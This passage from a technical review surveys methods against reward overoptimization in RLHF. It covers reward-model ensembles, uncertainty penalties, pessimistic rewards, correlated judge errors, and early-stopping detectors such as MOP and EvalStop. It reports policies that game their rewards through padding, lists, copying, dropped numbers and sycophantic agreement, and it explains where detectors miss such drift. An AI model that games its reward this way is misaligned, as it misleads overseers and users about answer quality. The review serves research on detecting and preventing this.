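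A simpler explanation is that conservative rules weaken the reward. Yan, Lou and colleagues (2024), in *Reward-Robust RLHF in LLMs*, point out that taking the minimum narrows the range of rewards, bringing them closer to a constant reward, which teaches a policy nothing. For five independent random scores, the minimum has about two thirds of the spread of a single score. Shrinking a reward by a third has the same effect as increasing the KL penalty by half, so this alone probably can't account for a twentyfold difference. It also can't explain the best-of-n results, because shrinking the scores doesn't change which response ranks highest.

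### Why the simulation suits ensembles

An ensemble can detect only errors that differ between its members, and this setup produces many of them. The proxies are much smaller than the gold model and have limited data, so the seed can greatly affect what each one learns. The wrong labels also have no pattern that would give all five the same bias. However, the gains persisted when the proxies were nearly as large as the policy and when 35 percent of the labels were wrong, so the result doesn't depend on one choice of size or noise level.

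The simulation can't reveal a bias toward length that the gold model learned from people. *Helping or Herding?* (2023) covers ensembles that fail because all their members share an error.

The simulation also doesn't track any side effect separately. Coste and colleagues observed length only in a few sample answers. Asked for the airport closest to Seattle, the PPO policy trained on a single reward model kept repeating that the airport was a major hub and a popular destination. Coste and colleagues suspect that the reward model had learned to favor long answers regardless of content. The ensemble policies' answers were shorter and less repetitive, though the uncertainty-weighted policy placed the airport 70 miles east of the city, when it is about 14 miles south of downtown. On another prompt, the same policy repeated nearly the same sentence about quick and easy access to data several times.

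These samples suggest that ensembles can curb the most extreme padding, at least when the padding also lowers the gold reward. Measuring this effect would require average answer lengths at matched levels of optimization, which Coste and colleagues don't report. They also limited answers to 256 tokens, and one of the single-model samples breaks off mid-sentence, so it might have been much longer without the limit. They did not measure sycophancy or the variety of answers to a prompt.

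### Cheaper ensembles

A five-model ensemble needs five times as much memory and computation as a single model to score each response. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Efficient Reward Model Ensemble*, reduced both by sharing most of the network among the ensemble's members. If the main network has M parameters and the final scoring layer has L, k separate models need k(M + L) parameters. A linear-layer ensemble shares the main network and gives each member only its own scoring layer, which takes M + kL parameters. A LoRA ensemble also gives each member an adapter, a small set of A trainable parameters that modifies the shared network, which brings the total to M + kL + kA. With three 7-billion-parameter models, sharing reduces the total from 21 billion parameters to a little over 7 billion.

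Members that share so much may also make the same mistakes. In best-of-n tests with three members, the LoRA ensemble did about as well as three separate models. It also did best under PPO, where the researchers could not fit three separate models in memory. GPT-4 judged the answers against a fixed set from an older model. On a second benchmark, which used two-turn conversations, the LoRA ensemble averaged 4.35 and the linear-layer ensemble 4.20, with error margins of about 0.1 each, so the LoRA ensemble's advantage is uncertain.

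Subtracting a multiple of the standard deviation from the mean made little difference. This seems to conflict with the PPO results from Coste and colleagues, but the plotted PPO runs lasted only 300 steps, compared with 3,000 in Coste and colleagues' experiments. The policy may not have had time to find the responses on which the reward models disagreed.

Yan and colleagues used five scoring heads on a shared 8-billion-parameter network. Each head outputs a mean and a standard deviation, and the mean from the most confident head serves as the nominal reward. The policy then trains on

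λ · (nominal reward) + (1 − λ) · (minimum over the heads)

where λ is now the weight on the nominal reward. They evaluated the policies on benchmarks of knowledge, reasoning and arithmetic, which the reward models did not score directly, so the results say something about side effects, though of a different kind from sycophancy or length. Ordinary RLHF lowered accuracy on some of these benchmarks, and the mixed reward limited the damage. With λ = 0.4, average accuracy was about 1 percent higher than under ordinary RLHF after 200 steps and 2.4 percent higher after 800. Training on the average of the heads tended to reduce performance late in the run.

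Another option is to merge the reward models into one. Ramé, Vieillard and colleagues (2024), in *WARM*, fine-tuned several reward models from the same pretrained network and averaged their weights. Models fine-tuned from a common start remain close enough that the averaged network is at least as accurate as the individual models are on average, whereas averaging networks trained from scratch would usually produce nonsense. The merged model takes no more compute to run than a single reward model.

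On a summarization task, a policy trained on the averaged reward model won 79.4 percent of comparisons against one trained on an ordinary reward model. Averaging six or ten models instead of two kept true quality high for longer but did not prevent its eventual collapse. Averaging also removes a warning signal, because the averaged model produces only one score and leaves no disagreement between models to penalize.

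Ramé and colleagues argue that weight averaging keeps what all the runs learned and dilutes what each memorized. This should help against random labeling errors. They found that averaging the models' scores does not fix these errors. They also note that tired or confused annotators fall back on simple cues such as length, bullet points and politeness. Every run can learn those cues from the same data, so weight averaging would probably preserve them.

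### Uncertainty from a single reward model

A developer can also estimate how far to trust a score without training a second model. Zhang, Ton and colleagues (2024), in *Overcoming Reward Overoptimization via Adversarial Policy Optimization with Lightweight Uncertainty Estimation*, use the reward model's last internal representation of a response, a vector e. The uncertainty of the score is

U = b · √(eᵀ M⁻¹ e)

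where b is a constant and M sums up the vectors of all responses in the preference data. Suppose the vectors have two components, and M has the value 100 for the first, which is common in the data, and 1 for the second, which is rare. A response of length 1 along the first component has an uncertainty of 0.1b, and one along the second has an uncertainty of 1.0b. The score is thus less certain when the response is unlike those the reward model learned from.

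In a gold-reward test with a 7-billion-parameter proxy, this estimate rose with the gap between proxy and gold reward. An ensemble of three 3-billion-parameter models, similar in total size, tracked the gap less well, especially on summarization.

The AdvPO training method improves the policy against the scoring layer that would rate it worst overall, within the range of uncertainty. An ensemble penalty instead treats each response separately, which can be overly pessimistic. AdvPO also compares the policy with a set of reference answers, which seem to matter a great deal. In human-assisted judging on summarization, AdvPO won 75 percent of comparisons with ordinary PPO and lost 18 percent. Against PPO with the same reference answers, it won 55 percent and lost 39. It beat the three-model ensemble by 77 percent to 20, but the ensemble had smaller reward models and no reference answers, so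 the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the uncertainty estimate.

AdvPO needs the reward model's training data to compute M, which developers often lack for a reward model that someone else built. Ono, Ackermann and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, avoid this by asking how easily a small change to the scoring layer would reverse an update. Their method, SignCert-PO, builds on a variant of GRPO in which a response's advantage is its score minus the group's average. The sign of the advantage determines whether training makes the response more or less likely. The smallest change that flips the sign is

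Δ = |advantage| / (distance of the response's features from the group average)

The method then multiplies the advantage by 1 − ε/Δ, where ε is the size of the error to guard against. If the advantage is 0.5, the distance is 2 and ε is 0.1, then Δ is 0.25 and the update keeps 60 percent of its strength. If the distance is 10 instead, Δ falls to 0.05 and the multiplier becomes −1, so training makes the response less likely even though the reward model scored it above average.

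In another comparison judged by a gold model, SignCert-PO had the highest win rate in most settings against methods including AdvPO and the uncertainty-weighted ensemble. SignCert-PO and AdvPO, which each use a single reward model, mainly guard against scores that the preference data doesn't determine well. If flattering answers are common in that data and usually win, these methods may treat the high scores of those answers as reliable.

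### Pessimistic reward models

Xu, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF*, make the reward model itself cautious before the policy trains on it. Their method, PET, repeatedly samples 64 responses to a prompt, picks the one the reward model scores highest, and trains the reward model to lower that score relative to a reference response. The reward model must also keep predicting the human comparisons correctly. High scores should then remain mainly where the comparisons support them.

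Policies with 1 billion parameters were trained to summarize text, and a larger language model compared their summaries with ones written by people. The table gives the win rate, with the KL divergence from the reference policy in parentheses.

| Reward model | With KL penalty | Without KL penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 40.2% (9.2) | 7.2% (192.6) |
| Pessimistic | 36.0% (11.6) | 40.8% (114.0) |

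Without the KL penalty, the ordinary reward model led to a collapse and the pessimistic one did not. But the best result with each reward model was almost the same, at 40.2 and 40.8 percent. On this task, the pessimistic model therefore made it possible to drop the KL penalty but hardly improved the summaries.

A KL penalty discourages every change to the policy, including changes in traits that no reward measures. The pessimistic policy moved twelve times as far from its reference as the ordinary policy with the penalty, for roughly the same win rate. Xu and colleagues take this as a sign that KL penalties exclude good policies, but the larger shift also leaves more room for changes in length or variety that a win rate doesn't measure.

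### Retraining the reward model

In all of these experiments, the preference data stayed fixed while the policy moved away from it. Coste and colleagues left open whether ensembles would still help if developers kept collecting new comparisons. Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi ran four rounds of data collection and training in a similar simulation for *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025). In each round, the current policy generated new pairs of responses to 1,000 instructions, the gold model labeled them, and the researchers trained a new reward model and optimized the policy again.

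Overoptimization shrank from round to round, with little improvement after the third. Some remained after four rounds in every setup the researchers tried. They used a KL weight of only 0.0001, a hundredth of the weight that had prevented overoptimization with the earlier ensembles, so a stronger penalty might have removed the rest.

Pooling the comparisons from every round to train one reward model worked best. The researchers also tried combining the reward models from successive rounds by averaging their scores, taking the lowest score or averaging their weights. With 70-million-parameter reward models, averaging scores or weights did no better than using the latest model alone. With 160 million parameters, averaging the scores and taking the lowest both came close to pooling the data. Unlike in the earlier ensembles, each member learned from a different policy's responses, so the members'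 disagreement reflects different data as well as different seeds.

The starting policy also mattered, and restarting each round from the original fine-tuned model was the most reliable. When the researchers instead continued from the previous round's policy, damage from early overoptimization persisted, and the average gold reward failed to rise above zero in the third and fourth rounds. Wolf and colleagues attribute this to falling entropy, meaning that the policy concentrated its probability on fewer and fewer responses. This left little variety among the responses in later rounds, and better reward models could no longer repair the policy.

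## Reward-model ensembles on human preference data

Ensembles did well in the simulated tests, where a gold model supplied the labels, but an earlier test on human comparisons had been discouraging. Gleave and Irving (2022), in *Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models*, trained ensembles on people's comparisons of summaries, then used the members' disagreement to choose which comparisons to learn from next. This worked no better than choosing at random. The rank correlation between disagreement and the models' actual errors was about 0.25 for three members and never exceeded 0.36, even with 42. Gleave and Irving suspected that the members were too similar because all came from one pretrained language model.

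In *Helping or Herding?*, a team at Google tested reward-model ensembles whose members differed in pretraining as well as fine-tuning. Using these more varied ensembles led to better answers but didn't prevent several large changes in style.

### Twenty-five reward models per task

The researchers pretrained T5, a Google language model, five times from scratch at each of three sizes (220 million, 770 million and 3 billion parameters). The five runs differed only in random seed, which set the starting weights and the sample of text. For each task, they fine-tuned every pretrained model five times with different seeds, which gave 25 reward models per task and size.

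A pretrain ensemble combines five reward models that differ in their pretraining seed. A finetune ensemble combines five reward models that share one pretrained model and differ only in their fine-tuning seed, like the ensembles Coste and colleagues simulated.

The three tasks were TL;DR, in which the policy summarizes Reddit posts; Helpfulness, in which it writes an assistant's next turn in a conversation; and XSum/NLI, in which it summarizes news articles and is rewarded for factual consistency. The reward models for the first two were trained on human comparisons. The XSum/NLI reward model is a classifier trained to predict whether one text follows from another, so it doesn't reflect human preferences between summaries.

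To keep the ensemble members' scores on a common scale, the researchers added a small training penalty on the squared sum of the two scores in each preference pair. Scores of 5 and 4 predict the same preference as 0.5 and −0.5, but only the latter avoid the penalty, because they sum to zero.

Two models served as evaluators in place of people. One was a larger T5 reward model trained on the same data as the ensembles. The other was PaLM 2, a large language model that had not seen the preference data and used a written prompt to judge pairs of responses.

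### Agreement on held-out data, disagreement after tuning

The 25 models were almost equally accurate on held-out comparisons. The 3-billion-parameter models averaged 71.4 percent accuracy on TL;DR and 69.2 percent on Helpfulness, with standard deviations below one percentage point. But the models gave different scores to the responses that optimization produced. This is an example of underspecification, in which many models fit the training data equally well but behave differently on other data.

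Best-of-n sampling makes the disagreement easy to measure. When a 3-billion-parameter reward model picked the best of 64 TL;DR summaries, the average score it gave rose from 0.67 to 2.88. Other reward models scored the chosen summaries at 2.63 if they shared its pretraining and 2.35 if they did not. The apparent gain was therefore about a tenth smaller when measured by models with the same pretraining, and about a quarter smaller when measured by models with different pretraining.

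Two reward models with the same pretraining picked the same summary out of 16 in 57 percent of cases, compared with 40 percent for models with different pretraining and 6 percent expected by chance. As reinforcement learning went on, the reward models' rankings of the policy's outputs became less alike, especially when the KL penalty was weak.

### Gains in overall quality

Ensembles depend on this disagreement, and using it improved the answers. The table shows how often the T5 evaluator preferred the selected response to one from the starting policy. The reward models had 3 billion parameters, and the ensembles averaged their members' scores.

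| Reward | TL;DR, best of 64 | Helpfulness, best of 32 |
|---|---|---|
| Single model | 85.3% | 77.9% |
| Finetune ensemble | 87.3% | 80.5% |
| Pretrain ensemble | 90.0% | 81.6% |

PaLM 2 also rated single models significantly worse on both tasks. It rated pretrain ensembles higher than finetune ensembles on TL;DR, but the difference on Helpfulness was not significant.

The rule for combining scores mattered less than the choice of members. On TL;DR, the pretrain ensemble won 88.3 percent of the time with the minimum and 89.5 percent with the mean minus the standard deviation, both slightly below the plain mean. With the smallest reward models, the conservative rules did slightly better than the mean.

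Ensembles helped more under reinforcement learning, but their protection was incomplete. The next table shows the T5 evaluator's average reward on Helpfulness when the policy was trained against the smallest reward models.

| Reward | KL weight 0.1 | KL weight 0.05 | KL weight 0.025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single model | 1.43 | 1.03 | −0.35 |
| Finetune ensemble | 1.50 | 1.50 | 0.04 |
| Pretrain ensemble | 1.51 | 1.75 | 1.22 |

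All three overoptimized at the weakest penalty, though the pretrain ensemble lost far less. With larger reward models, the pretrain ensembles showed no such drop. But PaLM 2 detected more overoptimization than the T5 evaluator did, which suggests an evaluator trained on the same comparisons as the reward models shares some of their errors.

Ensembles helped little on XSum/NLI. The researchers think all the models found the same simple way to earn a high reward, which was to write very short summaries.

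### Lists, length, copying and missing numbers

The researchers then identified by hand five ways in which the tuned policies had drifted from both the starting policy and the preference data. They tracked these changes while the policies trained against 770-million-parameter reward models, used individually or as a pretrain ensemble.

On Helpfulness, the share of answers formatted as lists rose to about 50 percent under the ensemble, compared with about 8 percent of both preferred and rejected responses in the preference data. On TL;DR, summaries doubled in length, as did the longest passage they copied from the post. Annotators had preferred slightly longer summaries with slightly more copying, and optimization greatly exaggerated both tendencies. On XSum/NLI, summaries became shorter and contained fewer numbers. Leaving out numbers is an easy way to stay factual because it avoids numerical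 errors.

A very small bias in the reward model is enough to produce an increase in lists like this one. Suppose the starting policy wrote lists 8 percent of the time, and lists scored the same as other answers except for a small bonus b. The optimal policy under a KL-penalized reward multiplies the odds of a list by e^(b/β), where β is the KL weight. Going from 8 to 50 percent multiplies the odds by 11.5, which requires a bonus of only 0.12 points at this run's β of 0.05. A 0.12-point lead corresponds to a predicted preference of 53 percent, so the bias would be hard to detect in a test of the reward model's accuracy.

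The ensemble in these runs averaged its members' scores. On Helpfulness, only three of the five members, used alone, also led to lists about half the time. Those three could raise the mean score for lists but not the minimum, so using the minimum might have limited lists better. The researchers also didn't measure sycophancy or how much answers to the same prompt varied.

### The arithmetic of a shared error

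If every reward model in an ensemble makes the same error, no rule for combining their scores can remove it. In this invented example, five models score a plain answer and the same content formatted as a list.

| Answer | Five scores | Mean | Minimum | Variance | Mean − 0.5 × variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 0.8, 1.0, 1.1, 0.9, 1.2 | 1.0 | 0.8 | 0.02 | 0.99 |
| List, one model adds 1.0 | 0.8, 1.0, 1.1, 0.9, 2.2 | 1.2 | 0.8 | 0.26 | 1.07 |
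| List, every model adds 1.0 | 1.8, 2.0, 2.1, 1.9, 2.2 | 2.0 | 1.8 | 0.02 | 1.99 |

When only the fifth model favors lists, the mean reduces its bonus to 0.2, the variance penalty reduces it to 0.08, and the minimum removes it. When all five favor lists, the mean and the minimum rise by the full 1.0, and the variance penalty doesn't reduce the bonus because the variance doesn't change.

Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, give the general form. Let each of J models score a response as q + c + uⱼ, where q is its true quality, c is an error common to all the models and uⱼ is the error of model j alone. If these errors are independent and the uⱼ are equally spread, then

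variance of the mean's error = Var(c) + Var(u)/J

expected disagreement = ((J − 1)/J) · Var(u)

Adding models shrinks the second part of the error but doesn't change Var(c), and disagreement doesn't depend on c. The scores alone can't establish that a common error exists, because the five models would produce the same numbers as in the last row of the table if lists really were 1.0 better. Distinguishing the two cases requires outside evidence, such as new human judgments or a direct count of lists.

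Afrin and Shihab also had five reward models pick the best of 32 answers to grade-school math problems. Ensembling raised the share of correct picks by about 3 percentage points over a single model. None of the more elaborate rules they tried for combining the models' scores, including taking the minimum and penalizing uncertainty, reliably picked more correct answers than taking the mean.

### Why the simulated results were more favorable

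Coste and colleagues had found that conservative ensembles with a small KL penalty prevented overoptimization. One reason for the difference is that the errors in their simulated labels were random, whereas people's habits, such as a slight preference for longer summaries, can bias every reward model trained on their comparisons in the same way.

The two experiments also measured the trade-off between KL and reward differently. Coste and colleagues tracked both during a run. *Helping or Herding?* trained a separate policy at each KL weight until it had roughly converged, which took up to 20,000 steps. The paper notes that a policy partway through training may not yet have reached the highest reward available at its KL, so it may not have fully exploited the reward model's errors either.

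But the main difference may be what the researchers looked for. The human-data results are also fairly favorable by overall score, particularly for pretrain ensembles with larger reward models. Researchers found the lists and the copying only by comparing the outputs with the preference data and counting instances of each.

### Correlated errors among model judges

Different pretraining seeds add some variety, and entirely different models should add more. How much this helps depends on how correlated the models' errors are. If the errors have equal variance and an average correlation of ρ, then J models are worth

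J / (1 + (J − 1)ρ)

independent ones. With ρ = 0.5, five models are worth 1.7, and no number of them is worth more than 2.

Several recent measurements of ρ come from language models used as judges. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) asked nine models from seven families whether one sentence follows from another and compared their answers with the majority view of 100 people. The average correlation was 0.39, so the nine judges provided about as much information as 2.2 independent judges. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, whereas independent errors would have produced less than one such case. The panel's majority vote was about as accurate as the best single judge on one dataset and less accurate on two others.

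Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, measured how strongly judges' errors on preference comparisons were correlated. The correlation was 0.36 to 0.39 between judges that differed only in their training seed, and averaged 0.24 between different models. By the formula above, five judges that differ only in seed are equivalent to about 2.0 independent judges, and five different models to about 2.6. This fits the modest advantage of pretrain ensembles over finetune ensembles.

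Stronger models also make correlated errors. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 come from three different companies and were each 91 to 93 percent accurate, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, which makes the three equivalent to about 1.4 independent judges. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) likewise reports higher correlations among more accurate models and among models from the same developer. But a panel with less correlated errors isn't always more accurate. In the tests by Hossain and colleagues, the majority vote of these three judges was more accurate than that of an eleven-judge panel equivalent to 3.8 independent judges.

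These correlations describe errors on fixed sets of items. A policy under optimization searches for responses that score well with the whole panel, so the panel members' errors could overlap more on its outputs. In *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026), a policy trained on math problems against a group of evaluators. The reward was smoother than with a single evaluator, but in both cases it kept rising late in training while accuracy fell.

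Disagreement between judges can still be useful during training. Liu, Harrington and colleagues (2026), in *Judging the Judges*, trained a 4-billion-parameter model on medical questions, with other language models scoring its answers against a list of criteria. On a separate medical benchmark, the model scored 0.296 and 0.338 when trained with each of two judges alone, and 0.307 when trained on the average of their scores. The result rose to 0.347 when training on the average ignored the roughly 5 percent of responses on which the judges disagreed most.

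Length was a problem here too. After training against a single judge, 97 percent of answers reached 4,000 characters, up from 4 percent before. With another judge, the share was 43 percent, and an explicit length penalty cut it to 0.2 percent without lowering the score. Liu and colleagues caution that their filter does not remove biases the judges share and may discard cases in which one judge correctly detects a problem that the other misses.

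### A test on sycophancy

Beigi and Jin, who also worked on *IR3*, provide a direct test. Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking*, trained reward models on human comparisons of assistant responses. They then measured how often the tuned policies gave up a correct answer when the user disagreed. The ensemble averaged several independently trained reward models. These are the results for Llama-2-7B, with length measured in separate runs on another task:

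| Training | Sycophancy | Helpfulness | Length in tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before RLHF | 36.2% | 41.3 | 148 |
| PPO | 71.8% | 77.4 | 346 |
| PPO with KL penalty | 57.6% | 67.8 | 271 |
| Averaged ensemble | 51.9% | 65.0 | 221 |
| Audited reward | 39.1% | 76.8 | 168 |

The ensemble undid a little over half of the increase in sycophancy but lost a third of the gain in helpfulness. The KL penalty is a good comparison because it only weakens the optimization. Relative to plain PPO, the penalty removed 1.5 points of sycophancy for each point of helpfulness lost, and the ensemble removed 1.6. On the two other models Beigi and colleagues tested, the ensemble removed 1.4 and 1.2 points, while the penalty removed 1.5 and 1.6. Most of the ensemble's effect on sycophancy could therefore come from weaker optimization.

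The result for length is more favorable. On all three models, the ensemble's responses were about 16 to 18 percent shorter than those under the KL penalty and overlapped about as much with the reference summaries, but they were still about 50 percent longer than before RLHF.

The last row of the table is the paper's own method, which trains a separate network, the auditor, to recognize exploitative responses from the reward model's internal representations and reduces the reward for responses it flags. On high-scoring responses, the reward model's scores hardly separated good answers from exploitative ones, but its internal representations did. Beigi and colleagues argue that methods based on disagreement do poorly here because the reward models learned the same biases from the same data. But they tested only an averaged ensemble, so the effect on sycophancy of using the ensemble's minimum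 score or penalizing disagreement remains unknown.

### Uncertainty that grows with distance

*Helping or Herding?* attributes shared errors to ensembles underestimating uncertainty far from the training data, although they estimate it well for responses near the boundary between preferred and rejected. A policy can move into regions where all the reward models extrapolate in the same wrong way.

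Suppose five reward models have learned from ordinary summaries to add about 0.02 points per extra word, with a standard deviation between models of 0.001. For a response 500 words longer than usual, the bonus averages 10 points, with a standard deviation of only 0.5. The standard deviation grows with length, but far too slowly to offset the bonus. Subtracting it leaves 9.5 points. If half the variance were subtracted instead, extra words would still raise the score until the response was 20,000 words longer than usual.

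The researchers suggest measuring distance from the preference data, so that an unusual response counts as uncertain even when every model scores it highly. The estimate that Zhang, Ton and colleagues computed from a single reward model's internal representations works roughly this way. Penalizing this uncertainty might well help with summaries twice the normal length, but it would also discourage good but unusual responses.

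A reward-model ensemble would probably do less to limit an increase in lists. About 8 percent of the responses in the preference data were already lists, so a single new list resembles the data. The increase is visible only across many answers, when half of them are lists, so detecting it requires comparing the policy's outputs as a group with the original data.

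## Stopping training when a detector signals overoptimization

The proxy reward keeps rising after quality has started to fall, so developers need another signal to decide when to stop training. Some watch a quality score, such as accuracy on a held-out benchmark, and stop when it drops. Others compute a statistic of the policy's responses, such as the share that look unlike anything the model wrote before reinforcement learning, or ask another language model to judge whether the policy has begun to exploit the reward. With any of these signals, the developer can only choose which checkpoint to keep, and must accept the length, agreement and variety of the policy's responses at that step.

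### Counting outliers

Miao, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*, propose a statistic called the Mahalanobis Outlier Probability (MOP). It depends on a special reward model, InfoRM, which compresses each response into a vector of 128 or 256 numbers before scoring it. InfoRM's training maximizes

I(vector; preference) − β · I(vector; response | preference)

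where I is mutual information, the amount that one variable reveals about another. The first term favors vectors that predict which response people preferred. The second penalizes vectors for carrying any other information about the response.

The calculation has four steps:

1. InfoRM computes a vector s for each of a set of responses from the SFT model, and for each of a set from the policy in training.
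2. The SFT vectors have a mean μ and a covariance matrix Σ. Each policy response gets a squared Mahalanobis distance from them, d² = (s − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (s − μ).
3. If the SFT vectors follow a Gaussian distribution, their d² follows a chi-squared distribution with as many degrees of freedom as the vector has components. This gives each policy response a p-value, the chance that an ordinary SFT response would lie at least as far out.
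4. MOP is the share of policy responses with a p-value below 0.01.

With two components, the cut-off is d² = 9.2. If SFT responses have a standard deviation of 1 on the first component and 0.1 on the second, with no correlation, a response two units from the mean along the first component has a d² of 4 and passes. A response half a unit from the mean along the second has a d² of 25 and counts as an outlier, because SFT responses hardly vary in that direction. With 128 components, the average d² is 128 and the cut-off is about 168.

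About 1 percent of ordinary responses should fall beyond the cut-off by chance. The real rate may be a little higher, because Miao and colleagues drop the SFT responses farthest from the center to make the rest look more Gaussian.

They tracked MOP while training four models of 7 to 8 billion parameters. With an ordinary reward model, MOP stayed low at first and then rose sharply, and the responses that GPT-4 labeled as reward hacking lay far from the SFT responses. Detecting reward hacking by this distance worked only with InfoRM's vectors, because many outliers in the ordinary reward model's internal representation were normal responses. A developer who wants to use MOP therefore has to train an InfoRM, even if only as a monitor.

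### Early stopping against a KL penalty

Miao and colleagues trained Llama2-7B against an ordinary reward model and used MOP to decide when to stop early. GPT-4 then compared the policy's answers with the SFT model's on two sets of prompts, AlpacaFarm and Anthropic-Helpful. On both, the early-stopped policy had a substantially higher win rate than the policy trained to the end, and it also beat a policy trained with a KL penalty. The KL penalty was a reasonable baseline because the researchers had tuned its weight by hand over eight values.

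However, both sets mostly contain ordinary requests for help, and the KL penalty was much more useful on prompts that test harmlessness. The paper's main results compare the two baselines with the same policy, one trained on InfoRM's reward, and the table shows how often that policy won and lost against each.

| Prompts | Against no penalty | Against KL penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic-Helpful | 58.5% to 13.9% | 64.4% to 9.9% |
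| AlpacaFarm | 55.1% to 15.6% | 45.2% to 19.9% |
| Anthropic-Harmless | 63.6% to 7.6% | 34.9% to 28.4% |

The penalty made the policy slightly worse on Anthropic-Helpful but closed most of the gap on Anthropic-Harmless. Miao and colleagues don't report an early-stopping result for Anthropic-Harmless, and the published comparison covers the prompts on which the penalty helped least. Early stopping might still outperform the penalty on Anthropic-Harmless.

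They also used the Mahalanobis distance as a penalty during training. On Anthropic-Harmless, GPT-4 preferred a policy trained on InfoRM's reward with this penalty to one trained without it, by 39 percent to 16. MOP stayed low throughout, but this is weak evidence of good behavior compared with the win rate, because the training directly reduced the distances used to compute MOP.

### Drift without outliers

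MOP tests each response separately, so it can stay nearly flat while the typical response changes. If length corresponds to one of 128 independent components and the average response becomes one standard deviation longer, the share of outliers rises only from 1.0 to about 1.2 percent, even though the average response is now longer than 84 percent of the old ones. An increase of two standard deviations would bring the share to about 2 percent.

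Measuring length directly would reveal a shift of one standard deviation immediately, because the average over 1,000 responses has a standard error of about 0.03 standard deviations.

Miao and colleagues asked GPT-4 to look for three blatant kinds of reward hacking: severe repetition, refusals of harmless requests and answers that stray far from the question. A polite answer that endorses a user's mistake needn't involve any of these, so the experiments don't show whether sycophantic answers would appear as outliers. InfoRM might even treat agreement as relevant information, because its training keeps whatever predicts people's preferences.

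### Two drops in a row

*EvalStop* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) presents a simpler rule, based on a quality score, for companies that run many customers' training jobs on shared GPUs. The scheduling program evaluates each job at intervals and counts consecutive drops in its score. If the score rises or stays level, the count returns to zero. When the count reaches k (2 by default for RLHF), the program ends the job, frees its GPUs and keeps the best checkpoint.

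Here is the rule applied to an invented run:

| Progress | 15% | 30% | 45% | 60% | 75% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score | 0.52 | 0.60 | 0.58 | 0.63 | 0.61 | 0.58 |
| Drops in a row | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |

The dip at 45 percent doesn't end the run, because the score recovers. The run ends at 90 percent, and the developer gets the checkpoint from 60 percent. This is good for the model's quality but saves little computing time. In the paper's tests, evaluating every 15 percent of the run saved 9.9 percent of the planned compute. The saving was 24.1 percent with evaluations every 5 percent of the run, and less than 1 percent with evaluations every 30 percent.

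EvalStop appears to detect overoptimization very well. Of the RLHF runs it stopped, 98.3 percent were overoptimizing (precision), and it stopped 99.3 percent of all overoptimizing runs (recall). It also stopped 1.5 percent of healthy runs, compared with 64.5 percent for a crude rule that stops runs halfway. A rule that stops runs when the training loss levels off caught only 38.3 percent of the overoptimizing runs.

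But Zhang and colleagues tested the rule on simulated jobs and score curves, without training any language models. The simulator gave 60 percent of the RLHF jobs a curve that peaks between 55 and 75 percent of the way through and then falls, gave the other 40 percent a curve that keeps rising, and then added random noise. The type of curve served as the true label, so overoptimization in this test means only that the score eventually falls, which is the pattern the rule is built to detect. Zhang and colleagues modeled the falling curves on the results from Gao and colleagues, and they say the main missing validation is a test on records of real training runs.

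The simulation measures how much noise the rule can tolerate. With a noise standard deviation of 0.05 on a score between 0 and 1, precision was 91.3 percent and recall was 88.9 percent. At 0.12, precision fell to 81.1 percent and recall to 69.6 percent.

Real runs can also level off, which the simulator's healthy runs don't do. If only noise moves the score, six evaluations will include two consecutive drops about 52 percent of the time. Ending such a run does little harm, but the developer would be wrong to conclude that the policy had overoptimized. The rule can also miss an uneven decline. Scores of 0.63, 0.60, 0.61, 0.57, 0.58 and 0.54 never drop twice in a row, although quality has fallen by nine points. Comparing each score with the best so far would catch this.

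### Picking the luckiest checkpoint

Small benchmarks are noisy enough to cause these errors. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a collection of practical lessons from reinforcement learning, describes a team that chose checkpoints by their accuracy on 36 questions. At an accuracy near 50 percent, such a test has a 95 percent margin of error of about 16 points. When the team measured its best checkpoints again with 500 samples, their scores were 7 to 11 points lower. The team had chosen between neighboring checkpoints based on score gaps smaller than the noise.

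The scores fell because the team had picked the highest ones, and high scores tend to reflect luck as well as quality. If ten checkpoints are equally good and their errors are independent, the highest-scoring one will score about 1.5 standard errors above its true level. That is 13 points with 36 questions and a little over 3 points with 500. In practice the inflation is smaller, because checkpoints from one run tend to miss the same questions.

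*Signal and Noise* (2025) reports that, across benchmarks, the variation in score from one checkpoint to the next correlated closely (0.9 or higher) with the variation from changing the random seed or the order of the training data. A developer can therefore roughly estimate this noise from a single run, instead of training several times, and ignore any drop smaller than the estimate.

A larger validation set makes checkpoint selection more reliable but doesn't guarantee that it beats keeping the last checkpoint. Chang, Zhang and Wu (2026), in *From Checkpoint Variation to Selection Gains in Supervised Fine-Tuning*, compared ways of choosing a checkpoint in 60 fine-tuning runs on math problems. Using about 300 validation examples instead of 32 raised accuracy on separate test questions by 0.32 percentage points, but the result was only 0.01 points better than keeping the last checkpoint (uncertainty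 range −0.33 to 0.35). Choosing the checkpoint with the lowest validation loss was 0.70 points worse than keeping the last one.

These were supervised runs with no learned reward to exploit, so the last checkpoint was probably a stronger choice than it would be after a long RLHF run. The comparison would still be useful in RLHF. Chang and colleagues also describe a simple check for inflated scores, which is to choose the checkpoint on half of the questions and then measure its advantage over the last checkpoint on each half. The difference between the two measurements is the part of the apparent gain that comes from choosing and evaluating the checkpoint on the same questions.

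New examples don't help detect reward exploitation if the scoring method has the same flaws as the reward. *PragReST* (2026), which trains models to understand implied meaning, saved a checkpoint at every step and chose among them by their training reward on held-out examples. It fixed this procedure in advance, which avoids hand-picking. The held-out score can reveal that a policy has memorized its training prompts, but a policy that has learned to exploit an error in the reward will probably score well on the new examples too. *PragReST* reported its final results on separate benchmarks, which gives some protection against this.

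### A safe stopping point in theory

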